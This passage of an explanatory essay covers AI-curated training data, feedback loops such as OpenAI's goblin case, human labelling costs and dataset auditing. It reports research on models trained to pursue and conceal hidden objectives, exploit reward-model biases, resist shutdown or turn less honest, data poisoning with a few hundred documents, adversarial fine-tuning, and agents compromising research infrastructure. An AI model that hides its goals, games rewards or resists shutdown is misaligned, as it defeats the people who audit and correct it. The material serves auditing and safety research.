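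It can also be what the developer wants. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward rises each round until only the highest-scoring kind of output is left. When each choice is made from many candidates, the process is mathematically equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train a model on people's preferences, except that the constraint keeping the model close to the original weakens every round. Whether the result is an improvement depends on whether the reward covers everything that matters.

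The researchers tested this with small pictures in ten classes. In each round, a model generated 50,000 pictures, and a classifier helped select 2,500 of them for further training. As expected, when the reward was the classifier's confidence that a picture showed an aeroplane, the model produced almost only aeroplanes within ten rounds. The classes also became unequal when the reward was the classifier's confidence in any class. Nobody had chosen a class to favour, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When two-thirds of the training data were real pictures, the proportions stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose.

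Real data limits the drift, as the last column of the table shows, but a lot of real data may be needed. For a curator that chooses among four candidates, the proof that the model stays close to the original data applies only if selected outputs make up less than a quarter of the training set. Deliberate manipulation is harder to stop. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) simulated attackers who tampered with the preference labels on 20% of comparisons and found that adding a limited amount of real data did not protect the model.

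The formula also assumes that the curator's preferences stay the same. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets them change as people get used to what models produce. Without outside reference data, whichever output has an advantage at the start eventually takes over, so the final result depends partly on the starting point. With enough reference data, the outcome is the same from any starting point.

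Sampling can miss minority languages and dialects because they are rare, and some quality filters already remove them more often than other text. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that low-resource languages and marginalised communities may experience collapse earlier and more severely.

### Whether better data is riskier than better algorithms

AI systems could improve themselves by changing their training data or their training algorithm. In *Supervising AIs Improving AIs* (2023), Pope, Dudney and Engeler tentatively argue that changing the data is riskier, because a model gets most of its behaviour from its data, while algorithmic changes tend to be "value neutral". For example, a new neural network design may make a model better at using its context, but it is unlikely to make the model more hostile to users. They also expect existing safety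 training to survive such a change with some adjustment. Supervising automated curation also seemed more urgent in 2023 because models could already do simple data curation well but were far from human level at AI research.

Their example of bias amplification starts with a model that is slightly biased against a demographic group. The model cleans its successor's training data by removing texts that it judges factually implausible. Because of the bias, it removes favourable texts about the group a little too often. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 900 favourable texts and 100 hostile ones, and each round wrongly removes 5% of the favourable texts. After ten rounds, about 539 favourable texts remain, and the hostile share has risen from 10% to almost 16%. This calculation keeps the bias fixed, but in their example the successor learns from the altered data and then does the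 next round of cleaning, so the error rate would grow.

The same thing could happen to a political attitude, a factual belief or a writing style. A model told to improve the quality of its data might rewrite many dialects and styles into the few it associates with good writing. Users could also cause the drift on purpose by getting a chatbot to express an opinion and then rating that answer highly.

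The meanings of words can also change. People control language models mainly through language, which works because the models learned from text that uses words in the ordinary way. Pope and colleagues point to maths training that rewards only the final answer. The answers become more accurate, but the written reasoning contains more mistakes, so it is a worse guide to how the model reached the answer. After many rounds of training on data that models chose themselves, an instruction to write "secure code" might no longer produce secure code, even though the model still described its work as secure. A person who checked only the description would miss the change.

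There are good reasons to doubt the general ranking. The paper itself says data curation should bring predictable improvements in each round, whereas a new algorithm can bring a sudden leap in ability. Someone who worries mainly about a system becoming dangerous before anyone has prepared for it could reasonably consider the algorithm riskier. The argument from urgency also weakens as models get better at AI research.

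The boundary between data and algorithms is also blurry. Pope and colleagues count loss functions as part of the algorithm, but they acknowledge that the human brain's reward circuitry works more like a way of labelling data. A reward in reinforcement learning is similarly ambiguous, because it is part of the training procedure but also determines which outputs the model learns to repeat, and it is not value neutral. Their argument is more convincing as a warning about anything that selects examples than as a comparison between data and code.

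They suggest keeping a strong connection to human-written data. One study they cite preserved almost all of a model's earlier abilities by mixing in just 1% of the old training data. But a system that repeatedly chooses which old examples to keep can build up its own bias.

### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes a real example of this kind of loop. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked it for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly as metaphors. The increase did not seem especially alarming at the time.

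GPT-5.4 used the words even more, so the company investigated again. ChatGPT then let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", told the model to be playful and to avoid taking itself too seriously. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Per response, the word was therefore about 78 times as common with Nerdy as without it:

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

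An internet fashion for mentioning goblins and gremlins would have spread more evenly, so the researchers suspected the training for the Nerdy personality. With help from Codex, they compared outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned either creature with other outputs for the same task. The reward that stood out was one OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets, it tended to give higher scores to the outputs with creatures in them.

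This explained why the model mentioned goblins in the Nerdy setting but not why it mentioned them elsewhere. The team therefore tracked the words during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. Although the reward applied only to the Nerdy setting, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, so the model had learned a general habit.

Reusing the model's output could then reinforce the habit. OpenAI describes the loop like this:

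1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a creature word.
3. The model uses the word more often in its training attempts.
4. Developers include some of those attempts in the fine-tuning data.
5. The next round of training makes the word more likely still.

A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

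In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered training data that contained creature words. Goblins became less common in GPT-5.4 once the personality was gone. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that when OpenAI's chief scientist asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn with text characters, the result looked more like a goblin. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception when they are clearly relevant. The instruction only hid the habit, and OpenAI published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

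The evidence for the cause is good but circumstantial. OpenAI didn't report retraining a model without the reward or without the reused outputs, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The main comparison required the reward scores, so nobody outside the company could have made it. An auditor with only the fine-tuning data would have found the mentions of goblins but not what caused them.

The case also differs from ordinary model collapse because a rare word became common instead of disappearing, and keeping the original human text would not have corrected the reward that caused it. The investigators could track the problem by counting uses of "goblin", but about four months still passed between the first clear sign and the retirement of the personality, and the next model had begun training before they found the cause. A gradual change in political attitude or in willingness to admit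 uncertainty has no single word to search for, and some traits can pass from one model to another through data that shows no visible sign of them.

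## Whether people will still be needed

People at OpenAI noticed the goblins in ChatGPT, although a coding agent helped them trace the cause. Several researchers and companies expect models to soon take over most of the production and selection of training data. These forecasts are more modest than the claim that nobody will be needed, and most of the forecasters would benefit if people believed them.

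### What the forecasters predicted

Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette argued in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022) that the central question in AI was changing from how to learn from data to which data to learn from. Minqi Jiang, then a researcher at Meta and a doctoral student, developed the idea the following year in *Software²*, an article in The Gradient. In ordinary deep learning a programmer supplies the examples, whereas a Software² system searches for or generates its own. Jiang predicted that over the next several years research investment would move from designing models to designing the processes that produce their data. He was forecasting demand for his own work, but the agents and self-play systems built since then suggest he was largely right. He also expected human guidance to be crucial to keeping such systems on tasks that people care about.

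Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predicted that data from agents' own interactions with the world would "ultimately dwarf" the human data in today's systems. They gave no date but called the change imminent. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with proof-checking software. Both men built their careers on reinforcement learning, the method they expect to take over, and Silver has since founded a company to pursue the idea. They still keep a small role for people, who would state a goal and report how satisfied they were so that the system could adjust its reward to match.

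In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a plan for a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, as Harvey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*. The Information attributes a more exact date, March 2028, to Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI reported that it had reached its intermediate goal of a "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under direction, and had made "strong progress" towards the researcher. OpenAI has an interest in making such claims, because it sells these systems and needs investors to believe in them. The planned researcher would presumably build datasets as part of its work, but OpenAI's stated aim is for it to work under human supervision.

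Brendan Foody, chief executive of Mercor, by contrast expects demand for human data to continue. Mercor hires professionals to write and grade training tasks for AI developers, so he is forecasting demand for his own product. Angelo (2026), in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’*, quotes him on the opportunity to teach models "judgment, nuance, and taste", which he describes as things only humans know. But once Mercor has taught a skill to a model, that skill no longer belongs only to humans, so demand can continue only if there are always more skills to teach.

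None of these people predicted that humans would have no part in training. They disagree about how much human data AI developers will want, and for how long.

### How much human text is left

The stronger claim, that developers will stop needing people, usually rests on an argument like this:

1. Human data is scarce.
2. Models can judge data as well as people can.
3. Computing power costs less than experts.
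4. So developers will stop using people to produce and judge training data.

The standard estimate for the first premise comes from the research group Epoch AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) puts the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality and for repeated training on the same text. The estimate is rough, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. If trends continued, developers would use all of this text between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if they trained models on unusually large amounts of text for their size.

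Some predicted dates for running out of training text have passed. *Software²* cited projections that training sets might outgrow the supply of good web text by 2025. In spring 2024, The Information described a forecast in Stanford University's AI Index that high-quality text would probably run out that year. Epoch was already revising its figures, and told Semafor that there would be enough public text for another five or six years.

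The 2026 to 2032 window has now opened. The K2 flagship's 15.1 trillion tokens of pretraining data amount to about 5% of Epoch's central estimate, and much of that text was synthetic. But Epoch's director told Semafor in 2024 that training sets were growing by 200% a year, while data on the internet was growing by about 7%. A set of 15 trillion tokens that tripled every year would pass 300 trillion in under three years.

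So public text is probably becoming scarce, at least for the largest developers. Scarcity normally raises the price of a good, so it doesn't make people less useful. A developer could pay people to write more, although they could never write enough for pretraining. According to press reports in July 2026, Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. At the average rate of $86 an hour that the company advertised in January, $4 million buys about 46,500 hours. If the contractors wrote 1,000 words in each of those hours, they would produce about 23 billion tokens a year, or 0.15% of what the K2 flagship used. Developers are instead buying the contractors' judgement, in the form of demonstrations, marking schemes and grades.

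Silver and Sutton think an agent faces an "impenetrable ceiling" when experts judge its plans before anyone tries them, because it cannot learn a better strategy that the experts fail to appreciate. The ceiling is higher than it sounds, since people can often recognise a better answer than they could have written. It matters most for discoveries that look wrong at first, and a model trained to imitate expert judgement would miss those too. Solving the problem requires testing ideas against the world rather than replacing human judges with models.

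### Whether models judge as well as experts

Models sort billions of web pages well enough that no developer would go back to human readers. It is less clear how well they make more difficult judgements. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which AI safety research proposals are worth pursuing. Choosing between proposals is hard in a similar way to curating data, because someone has to pick the more useful of two plausible options before anyone has tried either.

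The team had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. A comparison entered the benchmark if one researcher felt strongly confident about both proposals after the discussion and scored them at least two points apart. The team also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 comparisons. Scores from researchers who had not taken part in that discussion agreed with the chosen answer 77% of the time.

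The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. Guessing would give 50%. With only 92 comparisons, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and the best of 19 models guessing independently at random would typically score close to 60%. Fable 5 probably has some ability, because its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and it improved by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. General progress clearly hasn't carried over to this test, although a score somewhat below chance could be noise.

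Some of the failures look easy to fix. Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 69% of the 74 comparisons between proposals that answered different questions. If the same setup produced both figures, it agreed on only about a quarter of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on those pairs. Swapping the order of the proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

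Expert judgement is less reliable than the 77% figure suggests. Before the discussions, and without any filter for confidence, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Some had misread a proposal. Experts therefore beat models on cases where at least one expert sees a clear difference, but in ordinary cases a single expert's opinion is not much more reliable than a coin toss. The benchmark also treats experts' preferences as the correct answers, so a model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them.

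Results on other kinds of research judgement are more favourable to models. In *TasteVal* (2026), the best model beat the expert baseline at designing experiments. A personal blog post, *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, cites an Anthropic measurement based on real research sessions, in which Claude Opus 4.7 proposed a better next step than the researcher in 50% of cases and Claude Mythos did so in 60%. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

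Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, found almost the reverse. They gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. The two results may not conflict, because *IdeaTaste* scores proposals by how closely they resemble what people later did, so a model that proposed a better method than anyone used would score badly.

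The second premise is therefore true of only some judgements. Choosing which problem deserves attention seems to be among the harder judgements to automate, and in curation that means choosing what a model should become good at.

### What an hour of judgement costs

Good human labels are expensive. For TASTE, four researchers spent 90 minutes scoring and 60 minutes discussing each group of five questions. Over 45 questions, that comes to

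9 groups × 4 researchers × 2.5 hours = 90 hours

or about an hour of expert time for each comparison that survived. At Mercor's average rate the labels would have cost about $7,700, and experienced safety researchers may well charge more than the average contractor.

A model's judgement costs far less per item than a person's. The best model in *TasteVal* cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts it beat. For task writing, the easiest price comparison uses the benchmark by Luo and colleagues, where an agent running on Kimi K3 produced usable tasks for $11.88 each. An average Mercor contractor would have to write one in about eight minutes to match that price.

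Low prices per item haven't led to low bills, because researchers use more when prices are low. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of coding agents a day, at the prices the company charges customers. That would pay an average Mercor contractor for about seven hours. Researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day. People also still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

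Using an expert can still be the better choice when one decision affects a great deal of data. An hour spent finding a fault in a grading prompt could be far more useful than an hour spent correcting single grades. So the third premise supports removing people from routine items much more than removing them from work on the rules. Together, the three premises make a good case for using far fewer people per training example, but not for using none, because the second premise fails for some of the decisions that matter most.

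### Knowledge that nobody has written down

People who expect human data to remain necessary often start from tacit knowledge, meaning skill that an expert has never put into words. An experienced banker may see that a figure in a company's accounts is suspicious without being able to say at once what is wrong with it. A model learns from records, and no record of this skill exists until someone goes through the accounts and explains what is wrong.

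This is roughly what Mercor pays for. Its contractors use detailed marking schemes to grade work such as financial memos and legal briefs. In January it advertised rates from $10 an hour for bilingual workers to $150 for finance experts. This range suggests that specialised judgement, rather than the ability to produce text, is scarce.

One reply is that experts are no longer needed once their knowledge has been written down. Once enough bankers have explained what makes a figure suspicious, a developer can keep their explanations and train every later model on them. Under this argument, human experts remain necessary only if their knowledge changes, or if each new level of skill reveals another that nobody has described. Both seem plausible in law or medicine, where the rules and treatments keep changing, but less plausible for transcribing a video, which Mercor has also paid people to do.

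A model may also learn the skill without anyone explaining it. AlphaZero learned from which moves won, and found chess strategies that no human had written down. For work outside games, Silver and Sutton propose learning from measurable consequences, such as exam results for a language tutor or carbon dioxide levels for a climate scientist. For the banker, the equivalent would be whether the company later had to correct its accounts. An agent that works alongside bankers could also learn from their corrections to its work. Those corrections are still human data, but bankers supply them in the course of ordinary work, without anyone hiring a separate expert to curate them.

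Learning from consequences takes time, however. Silver and Sutton point out that a new drug still needs real trials, and they see this as a possible natural brake on self-improvement. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* likewise argues that missing data would slow a rapid rise in AI capabilities without preventing it. Until the consequences are known, an expert's opinion may be the best evidence available. Tacit knowledge is therefore a good reason to expect demand to continue over the next few years, but little reason to expect it to be permanent in any particular field.

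### Work that no program can mark

A related argument for keeping people is that many important tasks have no reliable verifier. Self-play degraded when models marked their own answers, so people have to mark the work if developers can trust neither a program nor a model to do it.

Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that models can be worse at tasks that are hard to check and still be improving at them. He thinks they are only a couple of years behind on such tasks. He argues that verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work but take longer, and that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others. He concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

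The evidence partly supports him. In *TasteVal*, the best model now beats the expert baseline at experiment design, which was supposed to require taste. Agents at Anthropic reduced ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The company concluded that automating this kind of training "could become practical in the near term". But it chose failures it could measure, and it acknowledges that its tests are only proxies for real misbehaviour.

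TASTE concerns a case where waiting for the outcome doesn't help much. Safety researchers often have to predict what future models might do, and they can't check their predictions until those models exist. By then a wrong prediction may already have done damage. Detecting deception has a similar problem, because it requires knowing what a model believes and intends.

Before a developer can trust a model to judge something that no program can check, it also needs evidence that the model judges well. It usually gets this evidence by comparing the model's judgements with people's opinions or with an outcome that people agreed to count as success. This could take fewer people than labelling a whole training set, and automation might reduce the number further. But if the developer stops checking altogether, it can't tell whether the model's judgement is still good.

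### Who chooses the values

Even if models became better than people at predicting every measurable result of a training decision, someone would still have to decide which results are wanted. No amount of data can settle that. David Hume is usually credited with the underlying point, that facts alone don't determine what ought to be done.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to help write a letter cutting a son out of a will. The developer asks 10,000 people what the chatbot should do, and 60% want it to write the letter without comment, while 40% want it to ask first whether the user is sure. The survey shows what these people prefer, but it doesn't settle whether the developer should follow the majority, whether the son's interests count, or whether 10,000 people from another country should have been asked. Surveying more people would make the 60% estimate more precise, but it wouldn't answer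 those questions.

The usual way to reduce the human labour is to have a model apply a written constitution, as Anthropic does with Claude. The company introduced the method, called Constitutional AI, in 2022. In outline:

```
for each request that might provoke a harmful answer:
    have the model answer it
    have the model criticise its answer, using a written principle
    have the model rewrite the answer
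fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers

for each of many requests:
    have the model write two answers
    have a model pick the one that fits a principle better
train a reward model on these picks
use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning
```

In ordinary training from human feedback, a person makes each of those picks. At a minute each, 100,000 picks would take about 1,670 hours and cost about $143,000 at Mercor's average rate. Constitutional AI avoids that cost for labels about harm, but in the original experiments people still judged which answers were more helpful.

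This is a strong reply to the claim that good behaviour requires many labellers, but a weaker one to the argument about values, because the values came in through the principles. In the example of the will, "respect the user's decisions" favours writing the letter, while "consider the people affected" favours asking first. If the document doesn't rank these principles, the model's ranking will depend on what it learned in earlier training. Anyone who wants a particular ranking has to notice that it is missing and add it.

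A developer could go further and have a model write the constitution too, or let it learn a reward from users' satisfaction, as Silver and Sutton suggest. They argue that the system could correct a bad reward when it detected signs of human concern, though they accept that this would not guarantee perfect alignment. But choosing to reward user satisfaction is itself a value judgment. A chatbot might satisfy people very well by flattering them, and the contractors who review ChatGPT's answers have instructions to look for that fault.

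None of this proves that a person will always choose a model's priorities. If nobody reviews the principles, training will still produce a model with some set of priorities. The argument about values shows that data can't justify those priorities, so a developer who leaves them to a model is still making a decision and can't defend it by saying that the data required it. Whether people should keep that decision is a separate question, and Pachocki thinks they should. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki described the core challenge as automating research in a way that "keeps people a part of the continued improvement process".

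### Why rising spending fits both forecasts

Foody's side can cite the growth in Mercor's payments to its experts. In January 2026, Angelo reported that Mercor paid them about $2 million a day, so the July figure of more than $4 million is at least double that after about six months. If models were replacing these experts, one might expect payments to fall.

But a developer that wants to automate a field may have to spend heavily on human data first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new field costs $10 million in its first year, $4 million in its second as models take over part of the work, $1 million in its third, and nothing after that. The developer adds more fields each year until there are none left to add:

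| Year | New fields | Fields in second year | Fields in third year | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $10 million |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | $24 million |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | $39 million |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | $54 million |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 3 | $19 million |

Spending rises for four years, even as models replace people in every field, then falls by almost two-thirds in the fifth. Foody's forecast is, in effect, that this fall never happens, because there will always be new fields or harder work in the old ones. His account and the replacement account predict the same spending through year 4.

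The amount spent is also a poor measure of how much human judgement the developer receives. Cox (2026) found in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that companies supplying workers to OpenAI had fired several contractors for having models do their work. One contractor said this happened "all the time". According to internal documents, reviewers must not use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation, or rely on AI detectors. They look instead for signs such as repetitive wording or suspiciously fast work, which would catch careless cheating more easily than careful cheating.

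The firings are some evidence that human judgement is worth paying for. Mercor told Cox that its experts' judgement is essential to the advancement of AI, but it has a commercial interest in saying so. The firings also have a simpler explanation, which doesn't require human labels to be better than a model's. OpenAI can run its own models, so a contractor who pastes in a model's answer is charging OpenAI for something it already has. OpenAI would also unknowingly lose an independent check on its models.

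Human labels can also be careless or deliberately wrong. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. A comparison between human and automated curation should therefore use the labels people actually deliver, including mistakes and sabotage, rather than those an attentive expert would give.

Someone would need to follow a single field over time to tell which of the two forecasts is right. A developer could take a field for which it has already bought plenty of human data, such as financial analysis, and train two copies of a model on equal budgets, one with new data from experts and the other with only data that models had written and graded. Independent experts would then mark both copies' work without knowing which copy produced it, and the developer would repeat the comparison with each new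 generation of models.

The replacement forecast is right for a field if the advantage from fresh human data disappears for good, and Foody is right if it keeps returning as the models take on harder work. Comparing the expert hours needed to enter each new field would also help, since replacement implies that later fields should need fewer than earlier ones did. Developers already have most of this information. Mercor's total payments are not a substitute for it, and even a sudden fall in them might only mean that its customers had started hiring experts directly.

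### Capability, behaviour and accountability

People are already unnecessary for most judgements about single items in pretraining data if the goal is to make models more capable, and they are becoming unnecessary wherever a reliable program can check the answers. They remain useful where expertise has not been written down or outcomes take years to appear. How long fresh human data will keep improving models is uncertain, but on current evidence the need for it seems more likely to decline gradually within each field than to end suddenly or last indefinitely.

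Developers still need people, though perhaps not many, to get the behaviour they intend from a model, and checking whether the model has followed its principles may become the bottleneck. Pachocki warns that developers can rely less and less on reading a model's written reasoning to check for misbehaviour, because advanced models can manipulate that reasoning or complete complex tasks without writing any. Faster curation by models doesn't make this checking easier, and it gives the people who do it more to review.

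People remain necessary for accountability, however well a curator model chooses the data. OpenAI reports that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. After discovering in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. A person can take responsibility for a decision like that without having read any of the training data, but it is harder to explain afterwards why a particular example was in the data.

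## What reading the data can and cannot reveal

Someone has to find a bad example in the training data before anyone can explain why it was there. Access to the data helps most with finding faults that are common and visible in the text.

### Auditing with and without the data

The auditing game that Goyal and colleagues cite comes from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues. One team of researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and not to reveal it, and four other teams tried to find out what the objective was. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, the model learned to exploit known biases in reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. To give a hypothetical example, if a reward model overrated answers with tables, the language model might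 put a table in a condolence letter.

Three of the four teams in the auditing game succeeded. Their techniques included behavioural tests, interpretability tools (which examine a model's internal activity) and analysis of the training data. According to the DeepMind paper, success relied heavily on samples of that data. The fourth team had neither the samples nor the model's weights, and it failed.

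In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), automated auditors worked without seeing any training data. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to admit it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the target to continue, raised that to 58.0%.

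For half of these models, someone reading the training data would probably have found the behaviour within minutes. The researchers had taught them the behaviour with 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. A person who read ten at random would have a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰) of seeing at least one demonstration. These models were also the harder half to audit by questioning.

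### How many items an auditor has to read

Few real faults take up half of a training set. If a pattern occurs in a fraction p of the items, the chance that n random items contain no example of it is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

when p is small. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one example, the auditor needs this to equal 0.05, which gives

n = ln(20) ÷ p ≈ 3 ÷ p

At two minutes per item, or about 500 words, the reading time grows quickly:

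| Share of items with the pattern | Items to read | Time for one reader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5 working years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 50 working years |

The formula also limits what an auditor can conclude from a clean sample. If an auditor reads 3,000 of the 7.75 billion web documents that the K2 Team ran through its classifiers and finds no case of a particular fault, the auditor can be 95% confident that the fault affects fewer than one document in 1,000. Nearly 7.75 million documents could still have it.

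This matters because even rare faults can affect a model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites research at Anthropic in which about 250 malicious documents were enough to affect models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the K2 pool, 250 documents would be one in 31 million, and an auditor would have to read about 93 million to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The number may not hold for much larger models, but it's a reason not to assume that a tiny share of the data is harmless.

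The arithmetic also holds only if the auditor recognises every bad example on sight. An auditor who recognises only one in five has to read five times as many examples, which is a problem for material like the subtly wrong health answers.

Searching takes much less work than sampling when the auditor knows what to look for. OpenAI could search its fine-tuning data for mentions of goblins because someone had already noticed them in ChatGPT's answers. Auditors can also group similar documents and read a few from each group, which helps if the bad documents resemble one another but not if they look like everything else.

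### Models that read for the auditor

A model can read three million documents without much trouble, though it may not notice what is wrong with them. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, tested an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 on 13 fine-tuning jobs, eight harmful and five harmless. All eight harmful datasets could pass ordinary content moderation. The agent audited each job 20 times with each set of tools and gave it a risk score. The researchers then counted how many audits of harmful jobs scored above a threshold, which they set according to how many false alarms they would accept:

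| What the agent could use | Detected with no false alarms | Detected with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model before and after fine-tuning | 0% | 1.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| Data, questions and summaries of the whole dataset | 41.9% | 43.7% |
| All of these, a harm test and a tool for running code | 6.2% | 56.2% |

Reading the data worked far better than questioning the models, but the agent still missed about three-quarters of the harmful jobs. It viewed examples one at a time, so it had the same sampling problem as a person. When other models summarised every example for it, its detection rate roughly doubled with false alarms held at 1%.

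The 56.2% detection rate is uncertain because each set of tools was tested in only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so a 1% false-alarm rate represents a single false alarm. With no false alarms, the same tools' detection rate was only 6.2%. If a company ran 10,000 fine-tuning jobs and ten were harmful, the best setting would flag about 100 harmless jobs along with five or six harmful ones, and a person would have to tell them apart.

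Newer models can predict the effects of training data better than people can. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with datasets of about 150 exchanges each. Most of the exchanges looked ordinary, but training on each dataset changed the model's behaviour in some unrelated way, such as making it act distressed. For a sample of 64 datasets, 21 machine-learning researchers and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read the data and predicted which of eight possible effects it would have. The researchers chose a correct effect in 63% of trials, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 86%. Guessing would score 50%, because many of the datasets had several effects.

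The model did better than the people, but 86% overstates how well it identified effects from the data. When it didn't choose the intended effect, it usually answered that the trained model would resist being shut down. That was true of 67% of the datasets, so anyone could score 67% by giving that answer every time without reading the data. If only the intended effect counts, the model was right 57% of the time and the people 21%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The people had a median of 2.6 minutes per dataset and looked at only ten examples in most trials, so a professional auditor might do better, though a professional wouldn't have a list of eight effects to choose from.

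Ye and colleagues built these datasets to be hard to predict, but the problem also occurs by accident. They cite Claude Opus 4.7, where data meant to teach business skills made the model less honest, which was discovered only after its release. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports that Anthropic left that part of the training out of the next version.

### When the auditor and the curator share blind spots

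The obvious way to audit a huge dataset is to have a capable model read it, but that model may well be related to the one that curated the data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pool contains 10,000 harmful documents and the curator model removes 90% of them. An auditor model that also catches 90%, but makes mistakes unrelated to the curator's, would find about 900 of the remaining 1,000. A second copy of the curator with the same instructions would find almost none and report that the data is clean, because the remaining documents are the ones it fails to recognise.

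Some evidence suggests that models make overlapping mistakes. Three models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family tried to predict the intended effects of all 6,575 datasets that Ye and colleagues made, and all three failed on the same 20%. If their mistakes were unrelated, each model would have to fail on about 58% of the datasets to produce that overlap (0.585³ ≈ 0.20).

However, their shared family may not be the reason the models missed these cases, since some datasets are hard for any reader. Claude Opus 4.8, which made four free guesses instead of choosing from a list, found no match for 19% of the collection. A better test would be whether a model from another company catches the cases that all three missed.

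*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a similar concern about Anthropic's safety tests. The models that evaluated Opus 4.8 came largely from its own family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. An auditor can measure blind spots by hiding known bad items in a dataset and counting how many the reader catches, but this only tests for faults the auditor has already thought of.

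### Recognising text that a model wrote

An auditor with a dataset of unknown origin may first want to know how much of it is synthetic. SynthSentry, the detector that Myakala and colleagues designed, takes three measurements of a whole collection:

- how varied the vocabulary is
- how quickly phrases become rare, going down the list from the most common
- how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is

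Synthetic text tends to contain fewer rare phrases, and different models tend to agree more closely about how predictable it is. The program compares each measurement with a reference sample from before generative models were common. If z is the number of standard deviations between a measurement and the reference average, and the three measurements are independent, the score is

√(z₁² + z₂² + z₃²)

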